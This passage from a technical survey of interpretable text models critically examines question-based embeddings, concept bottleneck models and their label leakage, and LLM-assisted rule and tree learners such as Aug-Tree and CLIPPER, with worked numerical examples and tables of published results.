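- LLaMA did better in one of the three people, and the questions' advantage in another disappeared when the analysis used all voxels instead of 100 components.
- The language models received only ten words of context, which may have held them back.
- A reported improvement of 43% appears on the graph as a rise from roughly 0.015 to 0.025.
- On recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, the questions were among the weakest predictors until the researchers added features of the sound.

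As a control, the reviewer also proposes reducing the language model's embedding to 35 numbers by the same procedure. If the smaller embedding did equally well with little training data, the advantage would come from having few inputs and not from the inputs being answers to questions.

In independent work, Kolling and colleagues had four language models rate each word in context from 0 to 6 on all 65 Binder properties, such as brightness or pleasantness, instead of answering yes/no questions. Over the whole brain, in seven people, these ratings did about as well as the 35 questions but worse than LLaMA-2 7B's contextual embeddings. Together, the studies suggest that readable inputs come close to black-box embeddings on this task but usually fall slightly short.

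The reviewer's deeper objection would apply even if the questions gave the best predictions. A positive weight for "Does the text describe a journey?" shows that activity in a voxel rises when stories describe journeys, but not why. As with a probe, rotating the inputs would change the weights but not the predictions, so good predictions can't show that the brain sorts language by these questions. Some visual areas have positive weights for questions about sensation and reflection, although the participants were only listening. In follow-up scans, the researchers played stories written to match particular explanations, and the resulting maps mostly correlated positively with the maps of the weights. The associations therefore hold for new stories, but the brain may still not sort language by these questions.

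### Redundant questions and wrong answers

The list of 29 questions is short, but its weights are easy to misread because some questions are near-copies of each other. The last two questions on the list, ranked by average absolute weight, ask whether the sentence "mentions" and whether it "references" a specific location or place. Three others ask about dialogue and three about sensations. The elastic net kept them all because its squared penalty is smaller when near-copies share a weight. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, whereas two weights of 0.5 add only 0.5 in total.

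On a scale where the top question scores 1, the two location questions score 0.547 and 0.545. If they always received the same answer and their weights had the same sign, a single location question would score about 1.09 and move from the bottom of the list to the top. It is therefore better to merge such questions before ranking them.

A wrong answer is worse because it makes the explanation false. Benara and colleagues tested four language models on 54 sets of texts, each with its own yes/no question. Average accuracy was fairly high, but it was close to chance on "Is the input about math research?" The negative examples came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes to most of them too. An embedding column built from those answers would have a misleading name, like a mislabelled SAE feature, but the error is easier to catch because anyone can read the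 text and answer the same question.

People disagree about the answers to many questions. Kolling and colleagues asked 921 people to rate how strongly properties apply to words, with and without a sentence around them. Agreement between individual raters was only 0.24 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The language models' ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.73 with the average of eight people, which is 75% to 81% of the highest correlation possible given the raters' disagreement. The models' ratings were also about one point too low on average. Readers could disagree about the Spielberg review too, since "long, and not good" may or may not count as a complaint about length.

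### When a second model imitates the answers

The training stories contain about 154,000 ten-word windows, so asking 674 questions about each requires roughly 104 million answers from each language model. Benara and colleagues therefore distilled the question answerer by training RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, to produce all 674 answers in one pass, using LLaMA-3 8B's answers as labels.

The small model's 88.5% match with LLaMA's answers on the test stories is hard to judge alone, since a model that always answered no would also match often if the correct answer to most questions is usually no. The brain predictions are better evidence. Their mean correlation was 0.111 with the small model's yes/no answers and 0.113 with its probabilities of yes, compared with 0.114 with the original answers. Benara and colleagues point out that each prediction draws on many questions and many windows,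 which reduces the effect of individual errors.

Explanations don't benefit from this averaging, because someone who wants to know why the model made a particular prediction has to read individual answers. At an 88.5% match, about 78 of the 674 answers differ for a typical window.

The meaning of the answers also changes. LLaMA receives the question as text, so rewording it can change the answer. RoBERTa has 674 outputs and never receives the questions. Each output is linked to its question only because it matched that question's answers on most of the training examples. An output named "Does the sentence include dialogue?" may have learned to detect "he said", which works in podcast stories but could fail on film reviews, whereas LLaMA would still be answering the question about dialogue.

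In effect, the small model is a dense embedding with 674 probes on top. If the probes were purely linear, with weights in a matrix $H$, the whole predictor would reduce to one ordinary probe on the embedding $x$:

$$\theta^\top(Hx)=(H^\top\theta)^\top x$$

The named answers in the middle would then restrict which probe the regression could learn but add nothing to the computation. Turning each output into a yes or no prevents this collapse and limits how much information an answer can carry. Probabilities carry more, because 0.6 and 0.9 both mean yes but may differ for reasons unrelated to the question. This is a form of leakage, which also occurs in concept bottlenecks. The extra information could be why probabilities predicted slightly better, although the difference of 0.002 is too small to tell.

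A user can check an explanation inexpensively by asking the original language model the few questions that contributed most to the small model's prediction, then recomputing the score with the language model's answers. If the prediction changes, the explanation was unreliable.

### Writing questions for any kind of text

QA-Emb's prompts were specific to stories and brains. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents CQG-MBQA, a method meant to produce questions that work for any text. The researchers found that showing a language model some examples tends to produce generic questions with too many yes answers. CQG-MBQA looks for questions that separate similar texts.

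It embeds 6.8 million texts with a dense model, UAE-Large, and sorts the vectors into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini receives 6 texts from inside it, 18 from the nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and writes ten questions whose answers should be yes for the 6 texts from the cluster and no for the rest. In Sun and colleagues' example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from sharks, but "Does it live in water?" doesn't.

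The language model then tries out each question on ten new texts, five from the cluster and five from outside:

$$\text{quality}=\frac{\text{yes answers inside}}{5}-\frac{\text{yes answers outside}}{5}$$

A question with four yes answers inside the cluster and one outside it scores 0.6. The method keeps up to four of the highest-scoring questions per cluster and drops any that closely resemble one already chosen, which leaves 9,614 questions.

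Sun and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million web passages would cost $244,551, or nearly three cents per passage. To avoid this cost, they pay about $31 for answers on a sample of texts, then train a small classifier for each question to predict the answer from a text's UAE-Large embedding. This brings the total for all the passages to about $41.

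The classifiers reproduce 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but always answering no would reproduce 88%. When a classifier answers yes, GPT-4o-mini also answers yes only 74% of the time, because the training counts a missed yes about 7.5 times as heavily as a false yes. Sun and colleagues explain the similarity of two texts by listing the questions for which both get a yes. If the errors were independent, GPT-4o-mini would also answer yes for both texts on only about 55% of the listed questions.

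The lists are also too long to be practical explanations of why two sentences are similar. In tests of sentence similarity, two sentences share 449 yes answers on average, compared with 1,467 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb.

### Questions arranged in levels

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) shorten these lists by arranging the questions from general to specific. They divide the same texts into 40 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into five until they have four levels, with nearly 5,000 clusters at the bottom. They then use Sun and colleagues' procedure to write questions for every cluster.

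Each specific question gets a more general parent from the level above. A language model turns the questions into statements, and a second model estimates how likely the specific statement is to imply each candidate parent. The candidate with the highest estimate becomes the parent. When an explanation would list several specific questions with the same parent, it lists only the parent.

The table compares the results with dense embeddings. Similarity is a rank correlation with human judgements, clustering measures how well groups of texts match their true categories, and retrieval measures how high the right passages rank in a search. All scores are averages, with a maximum of 100.

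| Embedding | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-Large, dense | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, dense | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| BERT, dense | 54.8 | 28.3 | 11.3 |
| Questions in the style of QA-Emb (10,654) | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA (9,614 questions) | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 (13,914 questions) | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 (3,462 questions) | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
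| Hierarchy, level 2 (861 questions) | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |

UAE-Large is the most informative comparison, because all the question classifiers take its vectors as input. Replacing those vectors with the fourth level's answers lowers the score by about 7 points on similarity, 4 on clustering and 25 on retrieval. BM25, a decades-old formula for matching keywords, scores 43.2 on retrieval, well above any set of questions. Benara and colleagues found the same weakness in a small retrieval test, where 2,000 questions did much worse than BM25, though combining the two did slightly better than BM25 alone. A search often depends on a particular name or number, and a general list of questions is unlikely to cover it.

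The hierarchy shortens explanations but doesn't itself improve accuracy. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA with 16,419 questions, it did about as well as their fourth level. They recommend the third level as the best compromise. When the list must be short and the classifiers answer yes only if they are confident, general questions from the upper levels tend to work better than the same number of specific ones, because specific questions get a no for almost every text.

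Scores on all three tasks were highest when the threshold for a classifier to answer yes was a probability of about 0.3. At that threshold, many yes answers are more likely wrong than right according to the classifier's own probabilities. Oda and colleagues warn that people may then disagree with the answers. Choosing the threshold by benchmark score therefore favours embeddings with less accurate answers.

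Merging questions also makes the explanation less faithful to the computation. The similarity score still comes from the specific questions, and the more general parent questions appear only in the explanation. For many pairs of levels, only just over two thirds of the specific questions imply their parents with a probability above 50%. The procedure also doesn't check whether the text would get a yes to the parent question. In one of Oda and colleagues' examples, a search query and a passage about low blood pressure both get a yes to a question about health or medical conditions, but the explanation replaces it with a different question, "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?"

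## Concept bottlenecks and information leakage

A concept bottleneck first scores a text on named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Question-based embeddings work this way, but the language model that answers the questions isn't trained on the labels. Many concept bottlenecks instead train a network to produce the scores, which takes much less computation than questioning a language model about every text. This training can also change what the scores mean. For example, a score named "slow plot" may come to include part of the overall verdict on the film, which makes an explanation that cites the slow plot misleading. Researchers use the term "leakage" for information about the label that the concept scores carry but the concepts' names don't convey.

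### Building a bottleneck for text

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks for images in 2020. For text, the design has three stages:

$$e=f(x),\qquad \hat c=g(e),\qquad \text{class scores}=W\hat c+b$$

A language model $f$ turns the text $x$ into an embedding $e$, a layer $g$ turns the embedding into one score per concept, and a linear layer with weights $W$ turns the concept scores into one score per class. A penalty on $W$ sets most of the weights to zero, so each class score depends on only some of the concepts, and a reader can recompute the last stage by hand.

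Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, describe a version called CB-LLM, which doesn't require anyone to label concepts. They build it in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "great chemistry between actors" and "lack of humor or wit" for film reviews. The film-review sentences of SST2 get 208 concepts.
2. An existing embedding model embeds every concept and every training text. The dot product of the two embeddings is the concept's score for that text.
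3. A correction changes these scores with the help of the true labels.
4. The researchers fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa, together with a new layer that has one output per concept, until the outputs resemble the scores.
5. They set negative outputs to zero and fit the sparse linear layer that predicts the label.

In the second step, the score of concept $c_j$ for text $x$ is

$$S_j(x)=E(c_j)\cdot E(x)$$

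where $E$ is the embedding model. Suppose the Spielberg review has the invented embedding (0.6, 0.8). The concept "slow plot", with embedding (0, 1), then scores 0.8. "Skilful direction", with (1, 0), scores 0.6, and "great chemistry between actors", with (0.6, −0.8), scores −0.28. The 0.6 is a mistake, because the review names a director without praising the direction. A dot product measures how closely two texts resemble each other, not whether one is true of the other.

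The advantage of dot products is speed. Scoring DBpedia's 560,000 training texts on 476 concepts took less than two hours, whereas asking a language model about each text-concept pair would take about 267 million questions.

### Accuracy and human ratings

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues tested CB-LLM on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news articles on four topics (AG News) and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia). For comparison, they built a bottleneck in which Llama 3 8B labelled the concepts in only 1,000 texts per dataset because of the cost. All figures are percentages of test texts classified correctly.

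| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
| CB-LLM with the correction | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |
| Bottleneck with concepts labelled by Llama 3 | 92.70 | 95.34 | 89.72 | 98.43 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a black box | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |

CB-LLM's claim to match a black box depends on the correction, which brings it within 0.6 points of the black box on all four datasets and slightly ahead on Yelp and DBpedia. The uncorrected version scores below the black box on all four. The paper's text describes even this version as clearly better than the Llama-labelled bottleneck, but the table shows it scoring lower than that bottleneck on three of the four datasets. The description is accurate when GPT-2 replaces RoBERTa.

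Crowd workers also rated how well each concept's name fits the texts on which its output is highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. The corrected CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for the Llama-labelled bottleneck. It scored much higher on Yelp, AG News and DBpedia, but the two tied at 3.47 on SST2. When workers compared the two models' explanations of the same prediction, they favoured CB-LLM about half the time. They never rated the uncorrected version, so the ratings can't show whether the correction improved the concepts.

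### What the correction step adds

The correction keeps a score only if it is positive and the concept comes from ChatGPT's list for the text's true class $y$:

$$S'_j(x)=\begin{cases}S_j(x) & \text{if } S_j(x)>0 \text{ and concept } j \text{ belongs to class } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Spielberg review is labelled hostile, so its scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.28 become 0.8, 0 and 0. If the dataset had labelled the same text favourable, they would have become 0, 0.6 and 0. A reader can therefore tell the label from which corrected scores are above zero, without knowing what any concept means. Terms from Roman law would work equally well as concepts, provided that somebody divided them between the classes and each text had a positive score for at least one term from its own class.

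A network that learns to reproduce the corrected scores therefore has to learn to predict the label. The researchers fine-tuned the black box on the same task, which would explain why the two models are almost equally accurate. The test results are sound because the correction applies only during training. The explanations are in doubt, though, because a high output for "slow plot" could mean that the plot is slow, or only that the network has classified the review as negative.

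Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate concept scores, but most of it more likely comes from label information written into the concept layer. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. The correction does remove some errors, such as the 0.6 for "skilful direction", but it also removes correct scores, since a hostile review that praises the actors gets a zero for their chemistry. It also leaves the positive scores for the true class unchanged, so it doesn't help distinguish hostile reviews that complain about the plot from those that complain about the jokes.

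The outputs do carry information beyond the label, however. On Yelp, the five top texts for "good breakfast options" are all about breakfast. On SST2, the top text for "clever and unexpected humor" mocks a film for relying on knees in the crotch and elbows in the face. That output seems to reflect the subject of humour but not the praise in its name. Several top sentences for "great chemistry between actors" praise a single actor.

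Removing a concept gives similarly mixed evidence. When the researchers switched off "overpriced", 2,726 Yelp predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found complaints about prices in 2,162 of those reviews. It found no clear complaint in the other 564, even though the "overpriced" output had been decisive there. Those cases could be due to leakage or to the language model's mistakes.

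Two experiments could settle whether the gain comes from the labels or from the meaning of the concepts. The first would keep the correction but replace the concepts with irrelevant terms, divided at random between the classes. If accuracy on SST2 stayed near 94%, the gain would come from the labels, and if it fell back to 90% or lower, the meaning of the concepts would matter. The second would have people mark which concepts appear in a set of reviews, then check within the negative reviews alone whether the corrected model ranks them better than the uncorrected one. Those reviews all have the same label, so label information couldn't improve the ranking.

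### How a score can carry the answer

Leakage can also occur without any correction. Take two concepts, "names a director" and "mentions the film-maker", that are always both true or both false, and suppose that they are unrelated to the verdict. An invented model gives four equally common kinds of review these scores:

| Review | "Names a director" | "Mentions the film-maker" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, names Spielberg | 0.90 | 0.95 |
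| Hostile, names Spielberg | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Favourable, names nobody | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Hostile, names nobody | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Every concept score is on the correct side of a 0.5 cut-off. But the score for "mentions the film-maker" is 0.05 higher than the other concept's score in favourable reviews and 0.05 lower in hostile ones. A linear layer with a weight of +100 on the film-maker score and −100 on the other turns this difference into 5 for favourable reviews and −5 for hostile ones. The predicted probability that a review is favourable is then 0.993 or 0.007, so all four verdicts are correct, but the explanation is nonsense. If the scores are rounded to 0 or 1, the difference disappears and the probability is 0.5 for every review.

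A sparse final layer makes this kind of leakage harder because the penalty on its weights discourages values as large as 100. The penalty helps less when small differences add up over hundreds of concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Most measures compare the predicted concept scores with the true concept values. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025. Task leakage is

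$$\text{task leakage}=\frac{\max\{I(s;y)-I(t;y),\,0\}}{H(y)}$$

where $s$ is a concept's predicted score, $t$ is its true value and $y$ is the label. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the entropy $H(y)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the label. In the example, $H(y)$ is 1 bit and the true concepts reveal nothing about the verdict. The score for "names a director" reveals nothing either, so its task leakage is 0. Each value of the other score occurs with only one verdict, so that score reveals the full bit and its task leakage is 1.

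Inter-concept leakage applies the same idea to two concepts, numbered 1 and 2:

$$\text{inter-concept leakage}=\frac{\max\{I(s_1;s_2)-I(t_1;t_2),\,0\}}{\sqrt{H(s_1)\,H(s_2)}}$$

It is zero in the example, because the two true concepts already reveal everything about each other.

Measuring task leakage one concept at a time can miss information that several scores carry together. If the model added the same random amount to both scores in the example, neither alone would reliably reveal the verdict, but their difference still would. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore proposes testing sets of concepts. It takes the concepts least correlated with the label and fits two linear classifiers, one to their true values and the other to their predicted scores. If the classifier using the predicted scores performs better, those scores contain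 information that the true values lack. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead counts as leakage any accuracy beyond the best achievable from the true concepts. In the example, that would be 50 percentage points, since the true concepts allow only guessing.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of image bottleneck. One has a task leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.052 to 0.108 for the others, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

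Researchers can also intervene on the concepts, replacing predicted scores with true values and checking whether the predictions improve. In the example, a user who sees a favourable review of a Spielberg film might correct "names a director" from 0.90 to 1. The linear layer's output is then 100 × (0.95 − 1) = −5, and the probability that the review is favourable falls from 0.993 to 0.007, so correcting the concept makes a correct prediction wrong. Correcting both scores would give a probability of 0.5.

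All these tests depend on reliable concept labels, except in the rare case where a user can supply the true values by hand. For text, the labels usually come from another model, whose errors can distort the measurement.

### Accurate bottlenecks with meaningless concepts

Two studies from 2026 show that a bottleneck's accuracy reveals little about its concepts. Both use images, but the mathematics also applies to text embeddings. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines designs in which one linear layer computes the concepts from a fixed embedding and another computes the label from the concepts. Together, the two layers are equivalent to a single linear probe, as in linear question-answerers. Such a model still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a set of 100 categories when its concepts were random strings of letters. With a nonlinear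 concept layer, meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

CB-LLM fine-tunes the language model and sets negative outputs to zero, so it doesn't reduce to a probe in this way. The comparison with irrelevant concepts would still be informative, and Tapli and colleagues argue that it should become standard.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study bottlenecks added to a trained network without changing it. When they replaced the concept layer with random weights, using the same number of random "concepts" as real ones, accuracy was nearly the same. Enough randomly weighted sums of an embedding's coordinates preserve most of its information, so the final classifier can in effect reconstruct the embedding regardless of what the concepts are called.

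The next experiment used synthetic pictures of shapes with known colours, textures and shapes. CLIP, a vision-language model, labelled the concepts for training. The bottleneck classified 99% of the pictures correctly, although only 56% of its concept predictions were right. Replacing the final layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes exposed the problem, as accuracy fell to 54%. With labels from another model, Grounding DINO, the same replacement reduced accuracy from 100% to 4%, barely above chance for 36 classes.

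Random labelling errors did far less damage. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a quarter of the true concept labels at random, the bottleneck still learned the concepts with 98% accuracy. Their analysis explains the difference. If $\tilde c(x)$ is the label used for training, $c(x)$ the true one and $f(x)$ the embedding, then training still finds the right concepts as long as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c(x))\,f(x)\big]=0$$

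that is, as long as the errors don't vary with the embedding. The errors that CB-LLM's correction introduces are of the harmful kind. It always deletes praise from hostile reviews and complaints from favourable ones, and whether a review is hostile is something that its embedding reveals.

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat such unfaithfulness as a separate problem from leakage because either can occur without the other. A model can detect something other than the named concept without passing on extra information about the label. Even when it detects the right concept, the decimal places of its concept scores can still encode the label.

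### Removing leakage

Rounding every score to yes or no does not remove all leakage. If a detector marks "skilful direction" as present in every favourable review, that score still reveals the verdict, although a reader who checks the scores can catch this. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the final linear layer with a language model that takes the names of the concepts as input instead of their numerical scores. The prediction then can't depend on small numerical differences, but nobody can recompute it by hand.

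Another remedy is to train the final layer on the true concept values, so that it never learns to use any other information in the scores. On AG News, Moreau and colleagues found that this kept task leakage to 0.028 but reduced accuracy to 86.6%, compared with 90.6% for a black box.

Their own method, f-CBM, adds a penalty for task leakage to the training loss:

$$\frac{\big(\hat I(s;y)-\hat I(t;y)\big)^2}{H(y)^2}$$

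The hats on $I$ mark estimates that change smoothly with the scores, which gradient descent requires. The square penalises a concept score for revealing either more or less about the label than the true concept does. The method also replaces each weight in the final layer with a curve, so a concept's contribution can level off at high scores.

On AG News, f-CBM matched the black box's accuracy of 90.6%, with a task leakage of 0.005. A "label-free" bottleneck based partly on CB-LLM reached 91.0% with a leakage of 0.212. On DBpedia, both bottlenecks were 99.2% accurate, but leakage was 0.003 for f-CBM and 0.383 for the label-free bottleneck. The label-free results are the closest available measurement of leakage in CB-LLM, though the paper doesn't specify whether that bottleneck included the correction step.

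When the researchers trained f-CBM on news articles with pictures, the scores for "athletic performance" early in training differed between articles about food, music and technology for no good reason. Once the penalty had taken effect, the three groups of scores nearly merged. In a separate comparison on the same articles, the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%.

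A model trained to minimise a leakage measure should do well on it, so the intervention test is more convincing. As Moreau and colleagues replaced more of the predicted concept scores with true ones, only f-CBM improved consistently. The label-free bottleneck hardly changed, and one other method got worse.

These results suggest that leakage is often unnecessary when the concepts cover the task well. A concept like "athletic performance" is a strong indicator of a sports article. f-CBM did less well on 15 species of birds, where it reached 79.3% and the black box reached 91.3%.

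### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most lists of concepts are incomplete, and that a model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate. For example, an animal classifier without the concept "scales" will be poor at recognising reptiles. When the list is incomplete, the label $Y$ depends on information in the input $X$ that the concepts $C$ don't include, so $I(Y;X\mid C)>0$. A model can use this information only if its predictions depend on more than the concepts.

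The paper calls such leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the concepts lack, and it must be separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting a concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid c,r)\big]$$

Here $c$ contains the true concept values and $r$ is everything else in the bottleneck. During training, the model receives the correct concepts when it predicts the label, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to use them and keep $r$ for information they lack.

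The main experiment classified photographs of birds using only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed inputs was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck without leakage. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved the leaky model too. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two training runs of the non-leaky model (4.5). Without the extra loss term, they shared only 2.0.

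This refutes the claim that leakage always makes concepts impossible to correct, but it is a weaker defence of the explanations. The two models' predictions must differ for at least a quarter of the photographs, and the named concepts can't explain the difference. Similar top-five weights don't show that the named concepts explain the predictions, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. A better measure would be the share of each class score that comes from named concepts.

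Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. But in a non-leaky bottleneck with 22 concepts, the concepts fully account for the final step of the computation, even though they can't account for everything that distinguishes one bird species from another.

Much of the disagreement is about what the model is for. Someone who wants an accurate classifier that accepts corrections has good reason to prefer the leaky model, but someone who needs a complete account of each prediction does not. Leakage is also more misleading in a named concept than in unnamed inputs. Readers can at least see that unnamed inputs leave part of the prediction unexplained, but they get a false reason when the score for "names a director" also encodes the verdict.

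### Adjectives for hate and counter speech

A bottleneck for online hate speech shows how an incomplete concept list affects a model that works on text. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) used a list of adjectives, such as "derogatory" and "prejudiced", compiled with social scientists, as the concepts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each adjective describes the text, and the adjective's score was the probability that the answer begins with "yes". They tested the method on five datasets of hate speech, trolling and counter speech (replies that oppose hate).

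The bottleneck's average macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight, was 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned black box. It scored slightly higher on two datasets but much lower on CONAN (0.630 against 0.746), where the task is to sort counter speech into seven types such as facts, questions and humour. Adjectives describe tone, and they probably say little about whether a reply is a question. When the researchers also gave the classifier an ordinary text embedding, its score on CONAN rose to 0.714, which fits the idea that the adjectives missed relevant information.

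Llama's parameters stay fixed and it doesn't learn from the labels, so training can't encode the label in the scores, as it may in CB-LLM. The scores could still contain more information than their names describe, as could QA-Emb's probabilities of "yes". A comparison with rounded answers would show how much this matters.

The final classifier is also harder to follow than a weighted sum. It multiplies each adjective's score by a factor that depends on all the other adjectives, then passes the results through a small neural network. A logistic regression on the same scores, which Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues included as a baseline, averaged 0.670. Replacing the neural network with a readable list of weights would therefore lower the average by about 0.015.

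## Rules and trees built with a language model during training

A written rule allows much less leakage than a concept score because it either matches a text or doesn't. Like phrase tables, rules and trees need the language model only during fitting, when it generates candidate tests that a search through a few hundred labelled texts would probably miss.

### Trees that test for groups of phrases

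A decision tree classifies a text through a series of yes/no tests, with each answer determining the next test. The standard fitting method, CART, tries every phrase at each branching point and keeps the one that best separates the labels. Each test checks for one exact phrase, so a test for "dreary" misses a text that uses "tedious" instead.

Aug-Tree, which Singh and colleagues introduced together with their phrase table, widens each test in a decision tree beyond a single phrase. CART first picks a phrase, and GPT-3 proposes 100 similar ones. The fitting procedure then tries the proposals one by one and drops any that make the split worse. The finished test checks whether a text contains at least one of the remaining phrases.

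Gini impurity measures the quality of a split. For $n$ reviews, of which a share $s$ are favourable, the total impurity is $2ns(1-s)$, which is zero when all the labels agree. Ten reviews, five favourable and five hostile, have an impurity of 5. If "dreary" appears in two of the hostile ones, splitting on it reduces the total across the two groups to 3.75. Adding "tedious", which appears in a third hostile review, lowers the total to 2.86, so it is kept. "Slow", which appears only in one favourable review, is rejected because adding it would raise the total to 4.17.

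A phrase that appears in no training review doesn't change the impurity, so it stays too. This lets the tree use words absent from the training reviews, but only GPT-3's output supports treating those words as equivalent to the original phrase.

Aug-Tree did better than ordinary trees on two-class versions of the four datasets that Singh and colleagues used for the phrase table. But all the trees did worse than the phrase-weight models. One likely reason is that a tree uses only the few tests along one path, whereas a phrase table adds up evidence from the whole text. Trees are better at combining words that are far apart. A path that tests for "not" and then for "good" can catch "not, for all its charm, good", which a table of short phrases misses. Singh and colleagues also combined many trees, which can improve predictions but gives the reader much more to follow.

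### Writing one rule at a time

In Aug-Tree, the language model only adds synonyms to a test that CART has already chosen. CLIPPER, the method of Kumar and colleagues, has a language model write the whole test. It is based on SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999 that builds each rule by trying out conditions one at a time. CLIPPER keeps SLIPPER's outer procedure and replaces that search with a coding model, by default Google's small and inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To find hostile reviews, it would work like this:

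1. Every training review has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At the start, the hostile and favourable reviews each have half of the total.
2. The program draws a sample of up to 100 reviews, favouring those with large weights, and shows it to the coding model with the labels.
3. The model returns one rule, a short Python function that should match many hostile reviews and few favourable ones.
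4. The program runs the rule on all the training reviews, not just the sample. It adds up the weights of the hostile reviews that match, $p$, and of the favourable reviews that match, $q$.
5. If the rule separates the classes well enough, the program keeps it and changes the weights of the reviews. Otherwise it discards the rule and adjusts a default score. Then it draws a new sample.

Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the rule's own weight is

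$$\alpha=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose the model writes a rule that matches when a word of praise follows "not" within five words, and that $p=0.20$ and $q=0.05$. The ratio $p/q$ is 4, so $\alpha=0.69$. The program multiplies the weights of the matching hostile reviews by $e^{-\alpha}=0.5$ and the weights of the matching favourable reviews by $e^{\alpha}=2$. Each group now has a total weight of 0.10, so the same rule would be useless in the next round and the model has to write a different one.

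The formula makes the total weight after this step as small as possible. That total is

$$Z=1-p-q+p\,e^{-\alpha}+q\,e^{\alpha}$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $e^{2\alpha}=p/q$. The minimum is $1-(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$, or 0.95 in the example. Multiplying the totals from all rounds gives an upper limit on the share of training examples that the finished classifier gets wrong. This is why the program judges rules by $\sqrt p-\sqrt q$, which rewards a rule for matching many examples as well as for being right.

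Anyone can classify a new review by adding the default score to the weights of the rules that match. The default is −0.50, and the Spielberg review matches the rule about "not" (0.69) and another about length (0.35), so it scores 0.54. Scores above zero count as hostile. A review that only complains about length scores −0.15 and counts as favourable. Rules that don't match contribute nothing, so most explanations are short. In the experiments on tables of data, the median number of rules per classifier ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 across the main versions of CLIPPER and the training sizes, though one version produced classifiers with anywhere from 1 to 74 rules.

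A rule from one of those experiments predicts that a person earns over $50,000 a year if they are married, are at least 30, have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. In this version, the coding model could query $p$ and $q$ before finalizing a rule. Without the age condition, $p$ was 0.141 and $q$ was 0.021. Adding the condition reduced $q$ to 0.016 and left $p$ unchanged, so the model included it. With 250 training examples and the small constant, the rule's weight is about 1.04.

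### Large gains on text and small ones on tables

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER on two spam datasets and three sets of review sentences. SLIPPER can only test whether words are present, so they gave one version of CLIPPER the same restriction. With 750 training examples, that version misclassified 16.4% of test texts, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. Allowing CLIPPER to write patterns over the raw text reduced its error to 14.8%.

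The YouTube comments dataset exaggerates the difference between CLIPPER and SLIPPER. SLIPPER's error there rose from 22.5% with 200 examples to 34.0% with 750, while an older tree method reached 6.6%, better than CLIPPER's 8.3% on raw text. On the other four datasets, SLIPPER's average error was still much higher, at about 24% against 16% for CLIPPER on raw text. But SLIPPER was more accurate than CLIPPER at predicting which of 55 medical calculators a patient's note calls for, at 30.9% against 28.5% with 3,302 training notes.

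The two methods were much closer in accuracy on tabular data. The next table gives average error percentages on seven datasets, including one for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company. CLIPPER could query $p$ and $q$ but was given at most 100 examples per rule, whereas SLIPPER searched all the examples. In the one-shot version, the same language model wrote a complete classifier in a single step.

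| Training examples | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
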